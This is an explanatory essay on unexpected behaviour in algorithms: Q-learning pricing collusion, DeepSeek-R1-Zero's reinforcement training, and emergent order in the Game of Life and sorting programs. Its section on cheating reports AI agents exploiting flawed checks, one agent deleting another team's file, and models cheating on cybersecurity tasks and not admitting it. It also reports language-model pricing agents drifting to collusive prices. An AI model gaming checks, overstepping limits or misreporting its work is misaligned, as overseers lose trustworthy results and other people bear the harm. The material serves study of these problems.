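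Memory and patience still made some difference. With both, even the sellers that updated every estimate reached a median price of 6.25, well above the competitive level, while those that updated one estimate at a time reached 10. But the second group had already reached 8.75 with memory but no patience, so most of its price increase did not depend on the threat of retaliation.

Abada and Lambin (2023) simulated the operation of batteries and showed that apparent collusion could come from imperfect exploration rather than sophisticated algorithms. They also found that a regulator who intervened during learning could steer the market to a better outcome.

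### Genuine and spurious collusion

In reply, *Algorithmic collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2023) calls collusion genuine if the prospect of retaliation sustains the high prices, and spurious if the algorithms have merely failed to discover that undercutting would be profitable. The researchers put their own sellers in a market like the one Asker and colleagues used, with a cost of 1 and a monopoly price of 2, and compared the two ways of exploring.

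Sellers without memory reached high prices when they started from inflated estimates. When they explored at random, they almost always settled on about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost. The same happened with sellers that had a memory but gave almost no weight to future profits. Random exploration led to high prices only when sellers had a memory and also gave substantial weight to future profits, and these sellers retaliated after a forced price cut.

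This is a good answer to the claim that the 2020 result came only from poor exploration, because the same exploration method produced competitive prices where punishment could not work. High prices persisted in the random-exploration test by Asker and colleagues, but this does not clearly contradict the result. They combined random exploration with inflated starting estimates, and Calvano and colleagues also found that such mixtures give intermediate prices.

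However, the comparison does not show that retaliation is strong enough to deter every profitable deviation. A seller with memory has to learn how to respond in 225 situations instead of one, so it has many more chances to learn a poor response.

### Testing frozen sellers

The most thorough test so far is *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, October 2026), which trained 1,024 pairs of sellers in the original market, then froze their estimates so that they could no longer learn. The average price was close to 1.78. When one seller was forced to cut its price, as before, the rival's price fell in 1,013 pairs, and the cut was unprofitable in 92 percent of them.

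The researchers then forced one seller to *raise* its price to the monopoly level. This helps the rival, which gains customers, but in 960 pairs the rival cut its price, to about 1.51 on average, before both returned to their usual prices. Epivent and Lambin had earlier seen the same reaction. The cut could still be a punishment, because a rule that punishes any departure from the usual prices would also react to an increase. The 2023 reply makes this point, though it also describes the behaviour as puzzling.

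The return to high prices is less informative than it seems. Once both tables are frozen, the last two prices determine the next two, so a computer can follow the sellers from all 225 starting points. In 914 pairs, every starting point led to the same final price or cycle of prices, so these sellers would return to it after any disturbance. Even pairs with random numbers in their tables returned to their earlier prices in 70 percent of trials, taking 14 steps on average. Trained pairs returned in 99 percent of trials, taking five steps on average. The extra fall after a small cut is also weaker evidence than it first appeared, because sellers that read their prices from a table can jump to any price on the way back.

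Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested whether deviation is unprofitable by holding each rival's learned rule fixed and calculating the most profitable long-term plan against it, taking the rival's reactions into account. On average, this plan earned 17.5 percent more than the seller's learned rule. In all but one pair, at least one seller could have earned more by deviating.

This seems hard to reconcile with the 0.2 percent loss that Calvano and colleagues reported. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the earlier calculation covered only a single price change followed by a return to the learned rule. A seller might lose by undercutting once and then returning to that rule, but gain by continuing to exploit the rival's reactions. They conclude that collusion survives "because deviation is never tried, not because it would not pay".

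The size of the gain depends partly on the training. The 1,024 pairs trained for a fixed two million periods, with regular restarts, while Calvano and colleagues trained their sellers until their behaviour settled. In five pairs trained with Calvano and colleagues' stopping rule, the gain did not disappear. It averaged 10.4 percent, though five pairs are too few for a precise estimate. A real competitor would have trouble finding the best plan, because calculating it requires knowing the rival's entire table.

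The sellers' high prices also depended on the partners they had trained with. When the researchers paired frozen sellers from different runs, the price version of the index fell from 0.67 to 0.13. If both sellers charged the price that corresponds to 0.13, their profit gain would be about 0.22. Calvano and colleagues had seen a similar fall, from 0.85 to about 0.20, when they first paired trained sellers with new partners.

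A scripted partner was programmed to charge a high price until a seller undercut it, and never again after that. 77 percent of the trained sellers undercut it within four periods, ending a profitable arrangement that the partner would have continued. This is strong evidence that the sellers had no general understanding of retaliation, but weaker evidence about the habits that each seller learned with its own partner.

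Q-learning can still produce a punishment rule. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso wrote two such rules by hand, and both fitted in the same table of 225 situations. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), a Q-learning program trained in self-play learned to reward cooperation and punish a deviation for one period. In the original market, retaliation makes a simple undercut unprofitable, but some other deviations would still pay off. The high prices survive partly because exploration fades before the sellers find those deviations.

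### From simulated sellers to real markets

Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel argue in *Artificial Collusion* that Q-learning finds collusive strategies too slowly to matter to a firm. The algorithm needs a million periods to learn, and at a discount factor of 0.95, profit 100 periods ahead is worth only 0.6 percent of its face value. They also object that the simulated competitors must use the same algorithm with the same settings and start at the same moment, although the first alternative pricing rule they tested did better. They suggest that this much coordination would itself require an agreement.

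Firms could do the slow learning in a simulator before using the program, as DeepMind did with AlphaGo. But while a Go program can use what it has learned against any opponent, a pricing program would face a competitor that behaves differently from the one it trained with. Calvano and colleagues found that when sellers with new partners were allowed to continue learning, they recovered much of their lost profit in less than a tenth of the original training time, though that could still mean tens of thousands of periods at real prices.

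The need for identical settings may be less of an obstacle. Conjeaud (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration*, analysed a game in which each owner chooses how much its Q-learning program explores. In every equilibrium, both owners earned more than they would by competing in the one-period game. The owners therefore don't need to agree on how much to explore, but both still have to use Q-learning. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) notes that there is no evidence that Q-learning is widely used in commercial pricing.

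The best-known field evidence comes from Germany, where Assad and colleagues compared local markets in which two petrol stations competed. According to the summary in *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), margins rose after both stations adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. Asker and colleagues report that the increase was up to 38 percent in an early version of the study. The pattern suggests that the interaction between the programs mattered, because software that was simply better at judging what drivers would pay should have benefited a single adopter too.

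However, Assad and colleagues had to infer which stations had adopted the software, and the price data do not show how it worked. High prices can also arise without anything like collusion. *Who Leads and Who Collects* cites work by Brown and MacKay in which all sellers' prices rise when one seller adopts faster pricing technology.

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer tested language models as sellers because, as *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) explains, the models do not need the long training that makes Q-learning impractical. They found that the models quickly reached high prices without being instructed to collude. Small changes to the wording of the instructions could substantially affect how high the prices went. As with the pretrained hide-and-seek agents, the strategy may have come from the text the models were trained on rather than from the market.

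Competition law generally requires an agreement, so it is unclear whether it covers programs that reach high prices without one. *Artificial Collusion* argues that authorities should concentrate for now on the more familiar problem of firms that use software to carry out a cartel agreement. Calvano and colleagues suggest that investigators could obtain a suspected program and test it in a simulated market, which they cannot do with a human manager.

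### Cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

If the sellers could charge only 1.78 or 1.47, their market would be a prisoner's dilemma. Each earns 0.323 if both charge the high price and about 0.222 if both charge the low one. If only one charges the low price, it earns 0.333 and the other earns 0.160. Each seller earns more by charging the low price, whatever the other charges, but both would prefer two high prices to two low ones.

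The dispute over exploration also arises in this simpler game. Banchio and Mantegazza studied Q-learners without memory, which should learn to always defect, the equivalent of charging the low price. With little random exploration, some pairs instead alternated between cooperation and defection. According to the 2023 reply, each learner updates only the estimate for its latest action, and the estimate for defection changes faster than the one for cooperation. The two estimates can then stay almost equal, so the learners keep switching. More exploration led them to defect.

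In *Collusion by mistake*, Lambin, Abada and Tchakarov also analysed two simple Q-learners in a prisoner's dilemma. In simulations, some more sophisticated algorithms exploited learners that only seemed to collude. Better algorithms might therefore reduce the problem in some markets. The simulations fit the large gains Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated for a seller that could plan against its frozen rival.

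Agents can also learn to sustain cooperation through retaliation. In 2018 Foerster and colleagues trained agents that accounted for how their own actions would change what the other agent learned. Pairs of these agents learned tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. Ordinary independent learners in the same experiments mostly learned to defect. Tit-for-tat responds differently to cooperation and defection, and it can cooperate with any partner that also cooperates, while most of the frozen pricing programs did neither.

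## Language models: reasoning habits learned from checkable answers

The pricing programs began with no experience of markets, but developers usually spend months training a language model to predict text from the web before they train it by reward. As with the pretrained hide-and-seek agents, it is hard to tell whether a habit that appears during reward training is new or was already in the model.

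Much of the argument concerns DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek rewarded the model only for correct final answers and for following a fixed layout. DeepSeek did not specify how the model should reason, but during training it began to write much longer answers and often rechecked its own work.

### What DeepSeek specified

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In RL terms, the text so far is the state, the next token is the action, and the network is the policy.

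R1-Zero began as DeepSeek-V3-Base, a network with 671 billion adjustable numbers that had learned to predict 14.8 trillion tokens of text, mainly from web pages and e-books. Developers usually then train a base model on examples of good answers. DeepSeek skipped that step because its researchers suspected that human examples would limit what the model could find for itself.

The training questions came from mathematics, programming and logic. The model was rewarded for correct answers under a fixed rule, which compared each final answer with the known one or tested the submitted program on a set of cases. A second reward, with equal weight, went to responses that marked the reasoning and the final answer as separate parts. The designers also instructed the model to give its reasoning before the answer, but they did not specify what the reasoning should contain.

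They avoided using another neural network as the judge because they had observed that such judges lead to reward hacking in long training runs. When they later needed one to train R1, a more readable successor, they used it only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps.

DeepSeek tested R1-Zero on the 2024 AIME, an American competition for high-school students in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Accuracy rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during training, well above the average human competitor. It reached 86.7 percent when the researchers took the most common of several answers to each problem. (*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) gives 71.0 percent where the current version of DeepSeek's paper has 77.9.)

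### GRPO with numbers

DeepSeek used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) to update the network based on rewards. PPO, the method used to train the Breakout and hide-and-seek agents, normally needs a second network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO instead compares the rewards for several answers to the same question.

For each question, the current network writes 16 answers. If their rewards are $r_1, \dots, r_{16}$, answer $i$ gets an advantage of

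$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

where std is the standard deviation. Suppose that a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of the 16 are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75}$, or about 0.433. Each right answer gets $(1 - 0.25)/0.433$, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets about −0.58. The format reward drops out if all 16 answers have the correct layout, because adding the same amount to every reward changes no advantage.

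The size of the advantage depends on how rare right answers are:

| Right answers out of 16 | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | – |

A rare success therefore counts for a lot, and a question that the network always or never gets right teaches it nothing. (In those two cases the formula gives zero divided by zero, which programs treat as zero.)

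Training then adjusts the network to increase

$$\frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16} \min\bigl(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\bigr) - \beta D.$$

$\rho_i$ is the probability of answer $i$ under the adjusted network divided by its probability under the network that generated it. Training raises this ratio for answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one. Clipping removes the gain from moving the ratio much beyond a set range, which keeps a few lucky answers from changing the network too much at once. $D$ measures how far the network has moved from a reference copy. DeepSeek set $\beta$ to only 0.001 and replaced the copy with the latest network every 400 steps, so this penalty slowed the drift without keeping the network close to its starting point.

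The formula can favor a way of reasoning even though it has no term for one. Suppose that 6 of the 16 answers include a recheck, and that 3 of those 6 are right but only 1 of the other 10 is. The advantages of the answers with a recheck add up to $3 \times 1.73 - 3 \times 0.58$, or about +3.5, and those of the other answers add up to about −3.5. The update makes rechecking more likely, so the next batch will probably contain more of it.

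The same calculation applies to any habit that correlates with right answers, whether or not it helps produce them. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so a useless phrase is reinforced as much as the step that solved the problem. Chance associations should mostly cancel out over the training run (10,400 steps with 32 questions each, or about 5.3 million answers), but a useless phrase that regularly accompanies good reasoning can survive.

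R1-Zero also learned to mix English and Chinese within one answer, which its designers did not want. DeepSeek suspects the cause was the base model's training text, which was mostly in those two languages. The accuracy reward did not depend on language, so it did not discourage the mixing. For R1, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. The answers became easier to read, but performance fell slightly, either because mixing had helped a little or because the language reward conflicted with the accuracy reward.

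### Longer answers and an "aha moment"

R1-Zero's answers lengthened throughout training, eventually reaching hundreds to thousands of tokens per problem. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes this growth "solely" to the model's own adaptation. That seems too strong, because the researchers also limited the length of answers. They doubled the limit from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens after 8,200 steps, and they report that both length and accuracy then jumped.

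Like an intervention test, the jump suggests that the extra room for longer answers was useful, much as extra steps at the start of a level helped the Sokoban network. But an answer that is cut off before its conclusion scores nothing, so part of the gain may have come from answers that could now finish.

Some of the lengthening may also come from the training method. Zichen Liu and colleagues (2025) pointed out that the usual version of GRPO has a length bias because it divides each answer's update by the number of tokens in the answer. A wrong answer with an advantage of −0.58 then gets −0.00058 per token if it is 1,000 tokens long, and a tenth of that if it is 10,000 tokens long. This can favor longer wrong answers. DeepSeek's published formula has no such division, so we can't tell from it how much this bias contributed to the length of R1-Zero's answers.

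The "aha moment" was a sudden increase in R1-Zero's use of the word "wait" when reconsidering its work. In DeepSeek's example, an intermediate version of the model was working on a problem about the equation $\sqrt{a - \sqrt{a + x}} = x$ when it wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and started again from the original equation. The researchers wrote that it was an aha moment for them too.

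The example is less impressive than its reputation. The algebra printed before the interruption is correct, the second attempt begins with the same squaring step, and the extract ends before any correction appears. The omitted lines could contain an error, but the example shows only that the network wrote as if it had noticed something, not that it found and repaired a mistake.

Counting the word "wait" is an imperfect way to measure rechecking, because a model can write the word without rechecking or recheck without writing it. A better test would remove the rechecks from a trained model's answers, let the model continue from there, and measure how often the final answer changed from right to wrong.

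### Was the habit already there?

Zichen Liu and colleagues also found self-checking in base models, including DeepSeek-V3-Base, before any RL. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites their work and a study by Gandhi and colleagues as evidence that base models already go back over their steps and check results.

This is unsurprising given DeepSeek's own account of the training data. The base model had read a large amount of mathematics and code, including many worked solutions. Some of the web pages also contained answers written by OpenAI's models, although DeepSeek says it did not add them deliberately. The paper describes RL as identifying and improving good solutions among the candidates that the base model can generate. R1-Zero therefore relied on human work more than its name suggests, since AlphaGo Zero learned from no human games.

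RL most likely selected the habit of rechecking, because GRPO can only strengthen what appears in the sampled answers, and rechecking appeared there from the start. It is less clear whether RL also enabled the model to solve problems that the base model could not.

### What pass@k measures

Researchers usually approach that question with pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is right, averaged over a set of problems. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ at each independent attempt, then for that problem

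$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k.$$

In practice they draw $n$ answers, count the $c$ right ones, and calculate the chance that a random choice of $k$ answers includes at least one of those:

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \bigg/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

Yue and colleagues (2025) compared base models with versions trained by RL on checkable answers. According to *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), they found that standard RL often improved pass@1, but the base models caught up when given enough attempts, since RL did not raise pass@k for large $k$ and sometimes lowered it.

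A hypothetical test with two problems shows how this can happen. The base model solves the first problem 10 percent of the time and the second 2 percent of the time. RL raises the success rate on the first problem to 80 percent, but the model now always tries the same approach and never solves the second.

| Attempts allowed | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 40% |
| 16 | 55% | 50% |
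| 256 | over 99% | 50% |

The RL model is far more useful for anyone who wants one answer, but it can solve a narrower range of problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* lists several later studies that agree with Yue and colleagues, and others that report less diverse answers.

A large-$k$ comparison is still open to several objections, one of which is that a model can get the right answer by luck. On a test where each answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, a program that guesses at random has a 64 percent chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts on one problem. A base model that eventually gives the right answer may have reached it by bad reasoning, and someone has to read its working to find out.

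Repeated failure also doesn't prove that a base model can't solve a problem. If it fails 1,024 times in a row, its true success rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.3 percent. And since a language model normally gives every possible next token a nonzero probability, it would eventually produce any given solution. Saying that the base model could already solve a problem therefore means little without saying how many attempts it would need.

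It is hardest to say whether a base model already had an ability when the solutions are long. Suppose that a proof requires 50 decisions and that the base model makes each one correctly half the time. It would find the whole proof about once in $10^{15}$ attempts, which in practice means never. If RL raises the chance at each decision to 98 percent, the model succeeds 36 percent of the time. RL only made steps that the base model could already take more likely, yet the trained model now produces a complete proof that the base model would not have. Whether this counts as a new ability depends on whether ability is judged by individual steps or by complete solutions.

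### Replies to the selection argument

The GRPO table shows a reason for pessimism. If the base model never solves a problem, all 16 of its answers are wrong and each has an advantage of zero. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* centres its analysis on this, because the problems that most require new reasoning provide no training signal.

But the argument assumes that success rates on hard problems stay fixed while the model trains on easier ones. If the model solves a hard problem once in 10,000 attempts, a group of 16 answers contains a correct one only 0.16 percent of the time. If practice on related problems raises that rate to one in 50, the figure rises to 28 percent, and the model can begin to learn from the hard problem. A curriculum, which introduces problems in a planned order, relies on this effect. The paper argues that such training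 can take a model beyond the abilities of its base model. It sets a reasonable standard for showing this, which is that the trained model must solve problems the base model could not, given the same large number of attempts.

Longer training may have a similar effect. In *ProRL* (2025), researchers at Nvidia trained a small model on a wide range of tasks for much longer than was then usual. The trained model solved some problems that its base model failed at every attempt. Such results contradict the claim that RL can never extend the range of problems a model can solve, but they don't show how often ordinary training does so.

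Lifan Yuan and colleagues (2025) studied whether a model can build new skills from old ones. They first taught a model made-up operations on strings of letters, then used RL to train it on problems that combined two of them. The model learned to combine operations, including in longer chains than it had practised. Further training on worked solutions, without RL, did not have this effect. Because the operations were made up, the model could not have read about them in its original training text, which makes this cleaner evidence than results on competition problems. However, the tasks are much simpler than real mathematics.

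Dharna and colleagues argue more broadly that learning from reward can be creative, producing new knowledge rather than only reproducing known play efficiently. One of their examples is AlphaGo's move 37. But Go is weak evidence about R1-Zero, which had no search procedure like AlphaGo's and trained on questions whose answers people already knew.

By October 2026 the dispute had narrowed. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* compares several explanations of the gain by intervening on the base model of one RL-trained model. It uses hard competition problems and gives both models the same budget for generating text. Its subtitle describes RL's contribution as "a few decisions the base model would not make". One pair of models can't settle the dispute for all training methods, but this claim is more useful than "creates" or "selects" because it points to particular places in a solution that others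 can check.

### A construction that surprised an expert

The strongest evidence that AI systems can find something new in mathematics is a set of 372 results that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Subhash Khot's conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, finding even a slightly better approximation than a standard method gives is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as solving any puzzle whose answers a computer can check quickly. The program Lean has verified a version of the proof line by line.

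In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes the first reactions of his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years. She wrote that the proof rests on "a completely new bizarre code with a noise test", built by a strange recursive construction. A code here is a redundant way of writing information, so that a few random checks reveal whether someone has tampered with it. The new code differs from the "long code" and "short code" used in earlier work.

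She was less complimentary about the writing. The paper cited earlier work without explaining why it applied, and she found it impossible to read without an AI's help. She still thought a proof might exist using another code, which she considers more natural.

She judged the proof against what people knew, whereas pass@k compares a trained model with its base model, so the two test for different kinds of novelty. R1-Zero's rechecking was already familiar to people and present in the base model. The code in the Unique Games proof was new to an expert who would have recognised a borrowed one, so the system can't simply have recalled it from its training text. People may also have been getting closer to solving the problem themselves. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026) describes three computer scientists who hurried to publish a milestone result of their own while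 rumours of the AI proof circulated.

None of this shows which part of the training was responsible. According to *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an unreleased internal OpenAI model produced the manuscripts, so outsiders cannot compare it with its base model. The idea for the code may have come mostly from what the model had read, from RL, or from a very large number of attempts with a computer filtering out the failures.

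Automatic checking also makes large $k$ useful in practice. One right answer to an ordinary question among 10,000 is of little use to a person who cannot tell which it is, but Lean can identify a correct formal proof among that many attempts. If a base model produced such a proof once in 10,000 attempts, people could find and use it, and the gap between pass@1 and pass@10,000 would be a matter of compute. To isolate the contribution of RL, someone would have to give the base model and the trained model the same tools and the same number of attempts at a problem that people have not yet solved.

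### Cheating on tasks

GRPO gives a positive advantage to answers that pass the check, even if they pass by cheating. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts at a programming task pass, but 3 of those 4 exploited a flaw in the check. The cheating attempts receive three quarters of the positive advantage, so training makes cheating more likely. This is reward hacking. The same process strengthened rechecking, and in both cases some of the sampled attempts must already contain the behaviour.

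In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) compared R1-Zero and DeepSeek-V3, which share a base model, on multi-step computer tasks that offered shortcuts alongside an honest solution. V3 took an improper shortcut 0.6 percent of the time, and R1-Zero did so 13.9 percent of the time. The paper describes 180 tasks per model, some linked in chains, so these rates would correspond to about 1 task for V3 and 25 for R1-Zero.

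The difference is much too large to be due to chance, but it does not isolate the effect of RL. Thaman notes that the two models differ in all their training after the base model. DeepSeek had trained V3 on examples of good answers and had also given it some RL, so the comparison is partly between a model trained on examples of acceptable conduct and one that was not. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the 13 models tested, never took an improper shortcut. Making the environment harder to exploit cut the rate of improper shortcuts by 88 percent with no loss in task success, which suggests that opportunity matters as much as training.

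More recent figures come from the security company Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests launched in December 2026. For each of 20 models, it reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives results from both ends of the list.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
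|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Small differences in this table mean little, since the margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is too large for such a margin to explain. Google's models alone range from 8.0 to 62.8 percent.

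Gray Swan counts attempts to fool a scorer as cheating, but according to Faisal, an agent also cheats if it reaches a goal in a way that undermines that goal or crosses a boundary it should have respected. In one run, an agent that was supposed to free space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. This is more like carelessness with other people's property than gaming a score, although an agent that learned only from a measure of free space would have had no reason to spare the file.

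Cheating rates also depend heavily on the test. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, audited 22 models on 23 tasks from a well-known cybersecurity benchmark. Of the attempts that passed, 37.1 percent involved cheating, and removing them lowered the average pass rate from 41.5 percent to 26.1 percent. Earlier audits of the same benchmark had found cheating in 0.3 percent of all logs and in 3.4 percent of successful attempts. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most did not admit it when asked. A model with a low cheating score on Gray Swan's ordinary tasks may still cheat often on harder ones. Thaman also found that models cheated more on difficult versions of tasks they had completed honestly.

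Telling a model not to cheat helps, but not reliably. In Kouremetis's tests, the strictest warning lowered the overall cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 percent. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and the warning made cheating more common in four.

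## Sorting programs and the Game of Life: unexpected behaviour without learning

Language models learn from so much text and so many rewards that it is hard to trace any one behaviour to its source. A four-line program has no such training history. If people can write and understand every rule of a program and still be surprised by the result, then unspecified behaviour doesn't require learning.

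### Gliders in the Game of Life

The mathematician John Conway invented the Game of Life, which Martin Gardner introduced to the public in *Scientific American* in 1970. It has no players. It runs on an unlimited grid of square cells, each alive or dead, and all the cells change together at every step:

- A live cell stays alive if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive. Otherwise it dies.
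- A dead cell comes to life if exactly three of its neighbours are alive.

Here are five live cells, marked #, followed through four steps:

```
.#..    ....    ....    ....    ....
..#.    #.#.    ..#.    .#..    ..#.
###.    .##.    #.#.    ..##    ...#
....    .#..    .##.    .##.    .###
```

The last picture is the first one shifted one cell down and one to the right. This pattern is called the glider, and on an empty grid it travels diagonally forever. The rules only switch cells on and off, so the word "travels" belongs to the observer's language and not the designer's. The 1999 emergence test requires this difference between the two languages.

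Conway's colleague Richard Guy noticed the glider while the group was tracking a different pattern by hand. We know more about what people expected before a second discovery. Conway, who had chosen the rules himself, conjectured that no pattern could grow without limit and offered 50 dollars to whoever settled the question. Within months, Bill Gosper and colleagues at MIT disproved the conjecture and won the prize with a "gun" that fires a new glider every 30 steps.

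Anyone can find out what a pattern will look like after a thousand steps by running it, but no general method can predict whether a pattern will ever do a particular thing. Streams of gliders can carry signals, and their collisions can act as a computer's logic gates, so for any computer program, someone can build a pattern that runs it. The builder could also add a part that sends a glider off in a certain direction only if the program finishes. A general method for predicting whether that glider will appear would then reveal whether any given program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do this for every program.

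The proof rules out a shortcut that works for every pattern, but many individual patterns can be predicted without running the game. A lone glider, for example, will move 250 cells along its diagonal in 1,000 steps.

### A sorting program that looks wrong

*Is this the simplest (and most surprising) sorting algorithm ever?* (Fung, 2021) describes a program that Fung named "I can't believe it can sort". The program moves a position $i$ through the list from start to end. For each $i$, it moves a second position $j$ through the whole list and swaps the two numbers whenever the number at $i$ is smaller than the number at $j$.

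If $i$ is to the left of $j$, a swap puts the larger number first, so the program seems bound to sort in decreasing order, if it sorts at all. It actually sorts in increasing order. For the list 2, 3, 1 it makes nine comparisons, and four of them lead to a swap:

| $i$ | $j$ | Numbers compared | List after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 and 3 | 3, 2, 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 and 3 | 2, 3, 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 and 2 | 1, 3, 2 |
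| 3 | 2 | 2 and 3 | 1, 2, 3 |

The first two swaps cancel out, which makes the program look even less promising. But the pass with $i = 1$ is still useful because it always brings the largest number to the front. Fung proved that after each later pass, the first $i$ numbers are in increasing order and the largest number is at position $i$. No number further right is larger, so comparisons with those numbers change nothing. Each of these passes just inserts one more number into the sorted part on the left.

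A list of three numbers has only three pairs that can be in the wrong order, yet the program made four swaps. Fung proved that the program never makes more than one swap beyond the number of pairs, and that exactly two lists of each length require that extra swap. For three numbers, the other such list is 1, 2, 3, which is already sorted. The reversed list 3, 2, 1 takes only three swaps.

Fung wrote every line of the program himself, but discovered by accident that it sorts. He was deliberately writing incorrect sorting programs, changed one loop of a standard method, and was shocked that the result still sorted, though this version did so in decreasing order. On a follow-up page, *Addendum to "Is this the simplest (and most surprising) sorting algorithm ever?"*, he recalls expecting the change to scramble the list, while other people assume that the extra comparisons make no difference.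 He blames a stubborn mental picture in which $i$ is always to the left of $j$.

The behaviour stops being surprising once one removes the steps that achieve nothing, because the remaining steps are a slow version of insertion sort, a standard textbook algorithm.

### Numbers that move themselves

In *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024) looked for unexpected behaviour in three textbook sorting algorithms. Morphogenesis is the process by which an embryo's cells form organs in the right places, and the paper uses sorting as a very simple model of organs lining up from head to tail.

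In an ordinary sorting program, one set of instructions moves all the numbers. Zhang and colleagues instead gave each number its own copy of a rule and let all the numbers act in parallel. There were three rules:

- **Bubble.** Swap with the left neighbour if it is larger, or with the right neighbour if it is smaller.
- **Insertion.** Swap with the left neighbour if it is larger, but only once all the numbers to the left are in order.
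- **Selection.** Start with the leftmost position as a target. Swap with the number there if it is larger. If it is smaller, move the target one place to the right.

All three rules sorted lists of 100 numbers. Over 100 runs, the bubble rule took 2,449 swaps on average, insertion 2,483 and selection 1,096.

The first two figures follow from arithmetic. The bubble and insertion rules only swap neighbours that are in the wrong order, and each swap reduces the number of inversions (wrongly ordered pairs anywhere in the list) by exactly one. A random list of 100 numbers has $100 \times 99 / 4 = 2{,}475$ inversions on average, so sorting it takes an average of 2,475 swaps, in any order. A mixture of the two rules took 2,476 swaps.

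### Frozen cells

The researchers then froze up to three numbers to imitate damaged cells. A frozen number no longer started swaps. In some experiments its neighbours could still move it, and in others it was fixed in place. To measure failure, the researchers counted the errors in the final list, meaning places where the order was broken. The self-moving versions ended with fewer errors than the ordinary programs.

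Nobody wrote a rule for coping with damage, but the tolerance is fairly easy to explain. With one frozen number that others could move, the bubble rule left no errors. Under that rule, either of two neighbours can start a swap, so an active neighbour starts any swap that the frozen number can't.

With one number fixed in place, the bubble rule left 1.91 errors on average and the selection rule left 1.0. Under the bubble rule, the other numbers cannot cross the fixed one, so those on each side sort themselves separately. This leaves an error on the left unless the fixed number is larger than everything on that side, and an error on the right unless it is smaller than everything there. For a random number fixed at a random position in a list of 100, this gives an average of 1.90 errors. The selection rule can swap numbers across the fixed one, so everything else ends up sorted and the single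 misplaced number breaks the order in only one place.

### Backtracking

Zhang and colleagues place more emphasis on "delayed gratification", in which a list becomes less orderly for a while before it improves. They borrow the idea from the psychologist William James, who contrasted a magnet stuck against a barrier with a person who walks away from a goal to get around an obstacle. Their index compares each gain in order with the loss that preceded it. As the number of frozen numbers increased from zero to three, the index rose from 0.24 to 0.37 for the bubble rule and from 1.10 to 1.19 for insertion. Selection showed no clear trend. Because backtracking increased with the number of obstacles, they argue that it isn't random wandering.

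But whether a list has moved backwards depends on how one measures order. Swapping the middle pair of the list 2, 4, 1, 3 gives 2, 1, 4, 3. This increases the number of neighbouring pairs in the wrong order from one (4 and 1) to two (2 and 1, 4 and 3), but reduces the number of inversions, which are pairs in the wrong order whether neighbouring or not, from three to two. Every swap under the bubble and insertion rules removes an inversion, with or without frozen numbers, so by this count those lists never move backwards.

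The ordinary programs backtracked too, so the effect does not depend on numbers that move themselves. Frozen numbers change which swaps happen and when. This alone could raise the index, even if nothing in the list responds to an obstacle.

### Grouping by rule

Once each number has its own rule, numbers in the same list can follow different rules. Zhang and colleagues assigned the rules at random, and every mixture still sorted the list completely, as long as all the rules sorted in the same direction.

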